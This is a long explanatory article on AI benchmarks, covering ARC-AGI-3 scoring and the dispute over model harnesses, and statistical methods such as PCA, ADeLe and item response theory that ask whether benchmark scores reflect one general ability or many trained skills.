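The first example fits the rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row". The second example rules that out, because the 2 lands on top of the 8. Coloured cells fall until something stops them, so the answer is 0 0 0 / 4 7 0 / 1 7 9.

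Remembering the answer to another puzzle would not help, because each puzzle has its own rule. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but requires longer reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

### A game with no instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the player sees a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and chooses an action, such as pressing one of five keys or clicking on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage. ARC Prize tells a model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply, but not what the keys do or what winning involves.

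In the public game ls20, a first-time player might press a key, see a small block move, and learn that they control it. Walls stop the block. A bar shrinks with each move, and when it runs out the player loses one of three lives. One enclosed area of the map contains a symbol, and a similar symbol appears in the corner of the screen, turned a different way. When the block crosses a certain marker, the corner symbol rotates. Once the two symbols match, the block can enter the enclosed area, which ends the level. Later levels add other ways to change the symbol.

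A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, plan a route, and apply what it learned on one level to the next. The designers generally require that random key presses complete a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. They accept a rate of about once in 355 for the first level of ls20 because first levels serve as tutorials.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares a model with a person

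The score rewards finishing levels in few actions. For each level, h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the model used. The level score is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

ARC Prize sets h, the human action count, using people who completed the level the first time they played the game. It ranks them by number of actions and picks someone near the middle, for example the person with the third-fewest actions out of four or five. If that person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the level score is (10/100)², or 1%. Reasoning does not count as an action, so reasoning longer between moves does not lower a model's score.

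Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the model completes the first k, the game score is

E = min[(1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)]

The first term is a cap that keeps very efficient play on early levels from making up for unfinished later ones. Suppose a game has five levels with a human baseline of 10 actions each, and a model completes the first four in 10, 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.25, 0.0625 and 0. The weighted total is 1 + 2 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 4 out of a possible 15, so the game score is about 27%. The overall score is the average of the game scores.

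A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25%. The percentages are therefore not shares of games solved, and a model can complete many levels and still score low.

To limit costs, ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as humans on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, because a model that finished at that pace would score only 4% for the level. But levels come in order, so a model that runs out of actions on an early level can't attempt the later ones, which carry more weight.

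The human baseline is also demanding, because it excludes everyone who failed a level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

### The scores from 2020 to December 2026

The first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, used the original puzzles. The winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model trains further on each puzzle's examples during the test. Around the same time, OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, made large gains on the same puzzles. Larger models trained only to predict text had made little progress on them for years.

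ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025. The winner of that year's competition scored 24% on its private puzzles, spending $0.20 per puzzle on computing, according to the organisers' technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). In the 2026 results, announced on 4 December, the winner scored 91.25% and four teams passed 85%, according to Faisal's article *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Commercial models, which the competition excludes, did slightly better. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

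On ARC-AGI-3, the leading models of March 2026 scored between 0.10% and 0.50%. The next releases did no better, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses for commercial models. The right-hand column gives results with a harness that keeps more of the model's memory. A harness is the software that presents the game to a model, passes on its actions and controls what it can remember.

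| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC Prize's common harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results table does not list the harness used for Fable 5.2's score of 97.7%. The table's scores for Argon and GPT-6.2 match their adapter scores, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

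Claude Opus 5 jumped to 30.2% without the adapter. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributed the gain to stronger logical reasoning. The model translated games into algebraic notation, wrote its own equations for reflections, and solved five games that no model had solved before.

The ARC-AGI-3 winner scored 72.56% in the competition, where programs run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, built on an open Qwen model. The system tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs to files it can consult after its working memory fills up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, though one of the selected entries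 used weights trained with reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize began with a deliberately plain harness that gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It reasoned that a generally intelligent system should not need help designed for the task, and that a clever harness would measure its builders' ingenuity.

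OpenAI argued in July 2026 that this setup had deprived its models of their normal memory. The models write out private reasoning before they act, but the harness discarded that reasoning after every action and kept only the moves and brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, and it gradually lost the record of what it had tried.

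OpenAI reran the public games on GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises old history instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Official scores come from the harder hidden games, so comparing the 38.3% with the model's official 7.8%, as some coverage did, exaggerates the gain. For the same reason, the 38.3% does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.2%.

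Chollet largely accepted the complaint. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. Using different settings for different companies makes comparisons less fair, but Chollet considered that acceptable if ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

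By September ARC Prize was publishing two scores, one from each of the two setups described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026). The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders cannot read, and compacts long conversations. Neither gives the model a strategy for the games.

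The same report gives GPT-6 Astra's results at several reasoning efforts, settings that control how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

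Extra thinking made almost no difference with the adapter. Under the Standard harness, it raised the score by 24 percentage points and nearly halved the cost, because the model needed fewer actions. This supports OpenAI's explanation. A model that keeps its reasoning has to work out the rules only once, while one that loses it has to rebuild them from its notes, which extra thinking helps it do.

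The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether GPT-6 Astra can reason through an unfamiliar game. A model that forgets a correct conclusion was still able to reach it, and people who play these games also remember their recent thoughts. The Standard score is a narrower but still useful measure of how well a model can decide what to write down for itself. The choice of harness also changes which model leads. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points under the Standard harness but trails it slightly in ARC Prize's table of top scores.

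Harnesses that do more than preserve memory make it harder to tell what the model contributed. NVIDIA connected Claude Opus 5 to AVO, a system it had first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. AVO has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent gets stuck. With AVO, the model completed all 183 levels of the public ARC-AGI-3 games and scored 100%, which was compared in headlines with its official score of about 30%. NVIDIA warns against attributing the difference to AVO. The runs used different reasoning settings, and the 100% comes from the public games only. AVO's interface is also partly based on ideas from VISTA, an earlier harness built for ARC-AGI-3 that had already completed the same 183 levels with Claude Opus 5.

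A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of general reasoning, since ARC Prize has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues used a harness called Schema, which has the model write the game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. They scored about 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, without changing the models' weights. But they used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, which a player facing a new game could not do.

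Schema does show that models which had scored poorly could do most of the reasoning if someone gave them a good procedure. Whether a procedure carries over to other games is a separate question. At ARC Prize's request, researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on games they had not seen. On a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. *ARC-AGI-3* seems right to conclude from this that the models could perceive the games well enough, and that a hand-made strategy that works on familiar games may be useless on new ones.

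### Evidence that models had learned the puzzle format

ARC Prize believes the best models' progress on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 came partly from practice on similar puzzles. One piece of evidence comes from its test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers, without the benchmark's name or the colours the numbers stood for. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, which is the code ARC-AGI uses.

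The model's training data must have included ARC-AGI material, since nothing in a grid of numbers indicates that 3 is green. This does not show that the model had seen the hidden puzzles, or even that Google had deliberately trained it for the test. The public puzzles have been online and widely discussed since 2019, so the model could have learned the color code from general web text.

Developers could easily have a model practise for these tests, though. They can have it invent puzzles and attempt them, check the answers automatically, and train it on the reasoning that worked. After millions of practice puzzles, a hidden test puzzle is likely to resemble one the model has seen, even if none is identical. Reworded duplicates of test questions cause a narrower version of the same problem.

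Competition entries show that specialised practice can produce a middling score on ARC-AGI puzzles without general reasoning. The 2025 ARC-AGI-2 winner combined invented puzzles with test-time training on a model of only 4 billion parameters. In 2026, Faisal reports, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is higher than the 2025 winning score, although the two scores come from different puzzles. A model that small, with no earlier training on general text, is very unlikely to reason well about law or medicine.

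Models that do well on the grid puzzles can also fail almost completely at the games. In ARC Prize's table, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scores 78.1% and 5.81% on the same tests. If the puzzles measured an ability to handle new rules of any kind, these models would probably do better at the games. The many-skills hypothesis easily explains the gap, since developers have had far longer to prepare models for the puzzles.

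The gap has other possible causes. The games require exploration and a long memory, while the puzzles do not, and squaring the efficiency gives clumsy but successful play a score close to that of failure. The table also doesn't identify the harness used for these two models. Their results are still a reason not to treat a high ARC-AGI-2 score as proof of general reasoning. The strongest models score above 90% on both tests, as the common-ability hypothesis would predict, but their developers also had the most resources to prepare for both.

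### Unfamiliar problems in words

A test can also reduce the value of learned knowledge without using pictures or games. General365 poses difficult reasoning problems in ordinary language and requires only school-level knowledge, so a wrong answer is less likely to reflect a missing fact. The best score was 62.8% in April 2026, when no model had reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so it is a poor guide to how the models of December would perform.

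An invented language also removes familiar wording. A model cannot have read text in a language made up for the test, so it has to work from the vocabulary and rules it is given. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reports that otherwise strong models had trouble with such tasks, which suggests that some of their success elsewhere depends on familiar language. But an invented language adds work, since the model must keep track of strange words while it reasons. A person who reasons well in English would be slower and less accurate in a language learned that morning. A fair comparison requires giving models and people the same problem in both languages, under the same conditions.

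### Whether a test stays unfamiliar

Each version of ARC-AGI has lasted for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted from 2019 to 2024. The best competition score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% to 91% in about a year. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 99.9% between 25 March and 3 September 2026, if one accepts the adapter score.

The many-skills hypothesis predicts that scores will start low and rise after a test attracts attention. Here the low starting scores are partly misleading, because the early harness withheld memory that the models normally have. With that memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games without new training. The hidden games also have their own rules, so practice on similar games would help only if it taught something that carries over, such as how to explore efficiently, guess at a goal and revise a mistaken rule. Those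 skills are broader than solving one type of word problem, but they may be of little use outside small turn-based games.

ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to track what was happening. Neither memorised moves nor trying everything could produce that efficiency on hidden games. The result is good evidence that the model can learn the rules of a new game from very little experience, which is much of what Chollet asked for in 2019.

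The score is weaker evidence that the developers had not prepared the model for these games. OpenAI staff were studying their models' play on the public games by July, five weeks before ARC Prize published Astra's results. They may never have trained a model on games of this kind, but they knew the format, and only OpenAI knows what was in the training data. The competition avoids some of this uncertainty because its games are more closely guarded and entrants must publish their code. However, its 72.56% score came from a program that people built specifically for ARC-AGI-3. No published score comes from a general-purpose model with known training data playing games of a kind its developers had never seen.

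ARC Prize plans to respond with another test, ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says it hopes to launch in the first quarter of 2027. The test is meant to measure the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The most useful results will be the first ones, from models that finished training before the format became public. Even in those results, a low score would not by itself show a lack of general reasoning, because a model could fail to invent a new idea and still draw correct conclusions in unfamiliar problems.

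## Statistical studies of many models' scores: one ability or many?

Across models, scores on different benchmarks are so strongly correlated that one number per model captures most of the differences between models. A common ability could cause this, but so could separate training in many skills. Some newer methods rate what each question requires or estimate which abilities it depends on, and one involves switching off parts of a model to see which scores fall.

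### How principal component analysis works

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces a large table of scores with a few weighted sums that keep as much as possible of the differences between models. The first step is to put all the tests on the same scale. For each test, the researcher subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation, so that a score of +1 means one standard deviation above average. The first component is then

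C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₖzₖ

where the z's are a model's standardised scores on k tests and the w's are weights whose squares add up to 1. PCA chooses the weights that make C vary as much as possible from model to model. It chooses the second component in the same way, except that it must be uncorrelated with the first.

Here is an example with two tests and four models, each newer than the last.

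| Model | Test A | Test B | A, standardised | B, standardised | First component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 | −1.34 | −1.27 | −1.85 |
| 2 | 40 | 45 | −0.45 | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 60 | 55 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 80 | 85 | 1.34 | 1.50 | 2.01 |

Both weights are about 0.71. Each standardised test has a variance of 1, so the total variance is 2. The first component has a variance of 1.98, or 99% of the total, so replacing the two scores with this one number loses almost no information. If the tests were uncorrelated, each component would account for half of the variance.

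Some correlations arise by chance, especially when there are few models, so researchers often run a parallel analysis, which applies PCA to random numbers in a table of the same size. They count a component as real only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component from the random data. Many studies also use factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each.

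### Epoch AI's general component and "Claudiness"

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks into one score per model. A model's score on the index predicts its results on the individual benchmarks well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component explained about half the variance. That component's main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics). A model that did well on one benchmark therefore tended to do well on the others.

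The second component was much smaller, and the parallel analysis put it on the borderline of what random data would produce. It had positive weights on benchmarks where the model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or doing simulated office work, and negative weights on two vision tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness". The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so it could equally be a contrast between the two companies' priorities.

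Few models had taken every benchmark, and Epoch AI filled the gaps using scores from the five most similar models. This may have made the pattern look tidier than it is. But other researchers have found a large first component in different data. Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports positive correlations between tests and a general factor, which accounted for about 66% of the variance across 591 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor with 75% of the variance in 156 models. The most recent of these studies, Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used scores published up to July 2026. The first component held 79.4% of the variance in the 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. (A configuration is a model at one setting of reasoning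 effort.)

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. One is the common-ability hypothesis, which it calls the "deep" world, where raising the one underlying ability improves everything. The other is the many-skills hypothesis, which it calls the "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately because customers want models that can do many things.

Epoch AI treats Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and agent tasks and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The evidence is slight, since the component is barely distinguishable from noise. It is also compatible with a mixture, in which a common ability drives most of the improvement and each company adds some specialised training.

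### Why correlation cannot decide between the hypotheses

Suppose that test A in the example measures algebra and test B measures contract law. The developer has a separate team and separate training data for each, and progress in one never helps the other. Both teams still make each new model better than the last. The correlation is the sum of the products of the two tests' deviations from their averages, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

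r = 1,900 / √(2,000 × 1,875) ≈ 0.98

These two skills share only a developer that kept working on both, yet they are almost perfectly correlated and a "general" component in PCA explains 99% of the variance, as would happen if both depended on one common ability.

Psychologists have debated a similar question since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, *g*, as the cause. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) distinguishes the correlation between scores from the claim that a single capacity explains it. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that scores also correlate if each test uses a different but overlapping set of small processes. In language models, these might include reading a question carefully, keeping track of names and doing arithmetic. Each would help on many benchmarks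 without being a general ability to reason.

The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test scores, less than in most of these studies of language models. This difference does not show that models have a more general intelligence than people because, as Krakauer points out, models are not a random sample from a population. Each is an attempt to improve on earlier ones, so newer models tend to score higher on every test. Most also learn from overlapping text, and their developers work to raise scores on known benchmarks.

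Models can also rank similarly on different benchmarks because the benchmarks share a format. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of capability and safety benchmarks. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks matched rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. Across benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format (multiple choice, exact match or a language model as judge) predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. The apparent common ability may therefore partly be skill at particular types of test.

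The number of abilities that researchers find also depends on their method. Zhu notes that two earlier studies used different rules for deciding how many factors to count, and one found three factors in 29 models while the other found eight in 60. In Zhu's own data, the standard rules all gave a single factor. But when Zhu hid one benchmark and predicted its scores from the other 11, using three factors gave modestly smaller errors than using one. With another type of prediction method, one factor gave smaller errors. A single factor seems to capture most of what the benchmarks share, but probably not all of it.

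### Checks that could decide

Epoch AI suggests testing the common-ability hypothesis with a benchmark that measures something unusual and that no model has trained on. The hypothesis predicts that scores on this benchmark would follow the general component. However, outsiders cannot tell what is unusual for a model without access to its training data. Epoch AI also suspects that tests on which top models do badly get more attention, which would bias the sample towards exceptions. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to the proposed benchmark, but the dispute over its harness and the uncertainty about developers' preparation limit what researchers can conclude from its scores.

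Newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Comparing models that had equal amounts of training would remove this tendency, but no public dataset allows that directly, so researchers adjust the scores instead. Zhu estimated how much each benchmark's scores rose with release date, subtracted that trend, and repeated the factor analysis on the remainder. In the example above, nothing would remain of test A, which rises by exactly 20 points with each model. In the real data, the first factor's share of the variance that the benchmarks have in common fell by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) studies an older set of models and adjusts for their size rather than release date. According to Zhu, this lowered the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.48.

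Much of the pattern therefore survives, but neither adjustment removes all the differences in training between models. Two models released in the same month can differ greatly in budget, data and the skill of their developers, and a well-funded company can afford to train every skill. If a common ability has improved steadily over the years, subtracting the trend also removes that improvement, as Zhu acknowledges.

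Another check is whether a model trained heavily in one subject improves in all of them, which would mean the skills have something in common. Krakauer found hints of the opposite. The first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released after reasoning training began in September 2024. Four models are far too few to establish a change, and scores on some of the benchmarks were close to the maximum by then, which by itself weakens correlations. A controlled training experiment would test more cleanly whether training in one subject raises scores in others.

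### ADeLe: rating what each question requires

All of these methods depend on which models the researcher includes. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) avoids this problem by describing the questions first. Its method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), gives every question 18 demand levels, each measuring how much of one ability the question requires.

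Eleven of the demands are abilities, such as attention, logical reasoning, and understanding what other people believe. Five are areas of knowledge, such as natural science. The last two, atypicality and volume, make a question harder without calling for more ability or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, tests or online, and volume reflects how long the question takes to read and complete. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

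Each demand runs from 0 to "5+", and as a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer correctly with each extra level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and does not see Anne move it to a box. Knowing that Sally will look in the basket may require level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

GPT-4o rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and 15 language models then answered the questions. To measure a model's ability in, say, natural science, Zhou and colleagues took the questions on which no other demand exceeded the natural science demand. They calculated the model's success rate at each level of that demand and fitted a curve that falls as the level rises. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

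For Llama 3.1 405B, which answered 62% of those natural science questions correctly, that level was 4.3. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. An ability measured this way depends much less on how hard the chosen questions are than an ordinary score does. It also does not change when researchers add other models to the study, whereas the components in a PCA can.

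A model's profile consists of its 18 abilities, and comparing the profile with a question's demands indicates whether the model will succeed. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning, and 4.2 in forming concepts and abstractions. The table compares its accuracy on four tests that people use to measure reasoning.

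| Benchmark | What the questions require | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Typically levels 2, 1 and 0 on those three abilities | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | More reasoning than GSM8K, but less than OlymMATH Hard | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but advanced scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Levels around 4, and sometimes 5 | 13.3% |

The model can easily meet the demands of GSM8K, while OlymMATH Hard is at or beyond the model's limits on several abilities at once. Zhou and colleagues say that reducing the model's quantitative ability from 4.5 to 3 would barely affect its GSM8K score, but reducing that ability to 1 would lower the score greatly.

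### How well the ratings predict success

For more exact predictions, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each language model to estimate, from a question's ratings, the probability that the model will answer correctly. They measured these predictions with the AUROC, which is the probability that the program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1.

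They compared it with two programs that work from the question's text. One is a version of Llama trained further for the purpose, and the other averages numerical codes for the words. A 2025 preprint of the same title by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues gives the full comparison, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained Llama | Word codes |
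|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks the program had trained on | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings predicted no better than the trained Llama on familiar tasks, but their predictions worsened less on new ones. The estimated success rates differed from the true rates by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Prediction worsened especially for reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83.

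Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure closely matches the AUROCs for these two models on familiar tasks, 0.88 and 0.87. But an AUROC of 0.88 does not mean that 88% of the predictions are right, and both models' AUROCs were lower on new benchmarks.

"New" here means new to the program that makes the predictions. The language models may well have trained on similar questions, or even the same ones. The results therefore show that success follows a pattern that carries over from one benchmark to another, but not that the models can solve problems unlike those in their training data.

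The pattern is still some evidence against an extreme version of the many-skills hypothesis. If models learned each benchmark as a separate trick, their results on 19 benchmarks would be little help in predicting their results on the twentieth. The pattern is consistent with a milder version, because a developer can train a skill that several benchmarks share. Atypicality is also one of the ratings, so some of the predictive power may come from models doing worse on unfamiliar questions, as they would under the many-skills hypothesis.

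The profiles also offer some support for a common ability. Reasoning models were better than ordinary ones at logic and mathematics, as their training would suggest, but also at picking out relevant information and at understanding other minds, a skill very different from mathematics. But only about 300 questions tested that last skill, and the models differed in many ways besides reasoning training.

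### What the benchmarks turn out to test

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what their makers say they do. They set two conditions. A benchmark's questions should demand the abilities it is meant to measure at an average level of at least 2, with a wide spread of levels, and they should demand all other abilities only at low levels. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. One set of civil service exam questions is meant to test logical reasoning, but the abilities that met the first condition were knowledge of applied science and of social science. MedCalcBench is meant to test medical calculation, but its questions mainly test whether a model can find the relevant details in a long patient record. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, and stricter or looser ones would change the result for some benchmarks.

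This helps explain why researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether language models can reason. The same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes both sides as partly right, because they are talking about different levels of difficulty.

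Difficulty cannot explain every disagreement, though. When a model solves a problem but fails after someone changes the names, the problem's demands are the same both times. We also can't tell from a logical ability of 4.3 how the model reached that level. It could have learned to reason in general, or its developers could have trained it on many problems up to about that level.

The ratings have their own limits because a language model made them. Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900 and agreed well with GPT-4o (an average of 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good), but some questions were beyond their expertise. GPT-4o also helped decide which questions to discard as faulty, and it was one of the 15 models tested. It was the most predictable of them, perhaps partly for that reason. Still, Llama 3.1 405B was nearly as predictable, and using DeepSeek-V3 as the rater gave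 predictions of similar quality, so the main result does not seem to depend on quirks of GPT-4o.

The age of the models matters more. The newest ones in the study date from around the start of 2025, and the best of them already solved many level-5 questions. Few questions in the set are harder. Models from late 2026 would probably answer most of the set correctly, so the method would have to estimate their abilities by extending the curves beyond the data.

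### Item response theory and BenchMIRT

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates people's abilities and the properties of questions together, from nothing but a record of who answered what correctly. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) gives a version for several abilities. With two of them, it is

P(correct) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

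Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ measure how much the question depends on each, and d measures how easy the question is. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A computer adjusts all these values to fit the observed answers as closely as possible.

Suppose a question is meant to test safety but depends mostly on reasoning, with a₁ = 2 for reasoning, a₂ = 0.2 for safety, and d = −1. A model with a reasoning ability of 1 and a safety level of −1 passes with probability σ(2 − 0.2 − 1) = σ(0.8) ≈ 69%. A much safer model, with a reasoning ability of 0 and a safety level of 2, passes with probability σ(0 + 0.4 − 1) = σ(−0.6) ≈ 35%, so the less safe model gets the higher safety score.

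In one question from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. In *BenchMIRT* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) analyzed 100 open-weight models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. BBQ scores had a correlation of 0.85 with the ability that Ai2 identified as general reasoning, and almost none with safety. Desai and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing rankings.

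Ai2 did not give the program labels for what each benchmark was meant to test. The program found two main dimensions, which Ai2 named safety and general reasoning. Using these dimensions, it correctly predicted 79% of the answers that Ai2 had withheld. Predictions based only on each model's overall score on the benchmark were correct 70% of the time.

All six reasoning benchmarks aligned with the same dimension, which fits the common-ability hypothesis. But the choice of benchmarks influenced this result, because the other ten came from a safety suite. The largest contrast in the data was therefore between safety and everything else, and finer divisions within reasoning would have been hard to see. The dimension may also reflect reasoning less than its name, "general reasoning", suggests. It correlated at 0.97 with MMLU-Pro, a broad exam that requires a good deal of knowledge, but at only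 0.70 with the mathematics benchmark MATH.

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) applied item response theory to MMLU, an exam of 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, and found that the groups its designers put the questions into do not measure a single interchangeable ability.

BenchMIRT is also dated, since every model in it came out by March 2025. Like PCA, item response theory estimates abilities relative to the models in the sample, so a new generation of models could produce different dimensions. The method also cannot distinguish a common ability from similar amounts of training in many skills, because it uses only the pattern of right and wrong answers.

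### Looking inside the models

Changing a model and measuring how its scores change gives more direct evidence about what those scores depend on. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They chose ten abilities, such as deduction, quantitative reasoning and recall of facts, and had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each. Outside experts matched a sample of the questions to the intended ability 92.2% of the time.

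The researchers then estimated how much each of the model's weights mattered for each ability. They multiplied the weight by the gradient, which measures how quickly the model's error changes as the weight changes. For each ability, they set the most important 1.024% of the weights in certain layers to zero and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. The ability's impact on a benchmark is

impact = (original accuracy − damaged accuracy) / (original accuracy − accuracy from guessing)

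Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 77.3% of GSM8K's arithmetic word problems, where guessing would score about zero. Removing the weights for quantitative reasoning lowered its accuracy to 74.2%, an impact of 0.04, and removing those for recalling details from a passage lowered it slightly more, to 73.5%. The largest impacts on GSM8K came from factual knowledge and from understanding how the things in a text relate to one another. LogiQA, a benchmark of logical reasoning, depended most on common sense and on understanding the order of events, and only modestly on deduction. Removing the weights for factual knowledge slightly raised LogiQA scores, possibly because outside knowledge leads a model to answers that do not follow from the passage.

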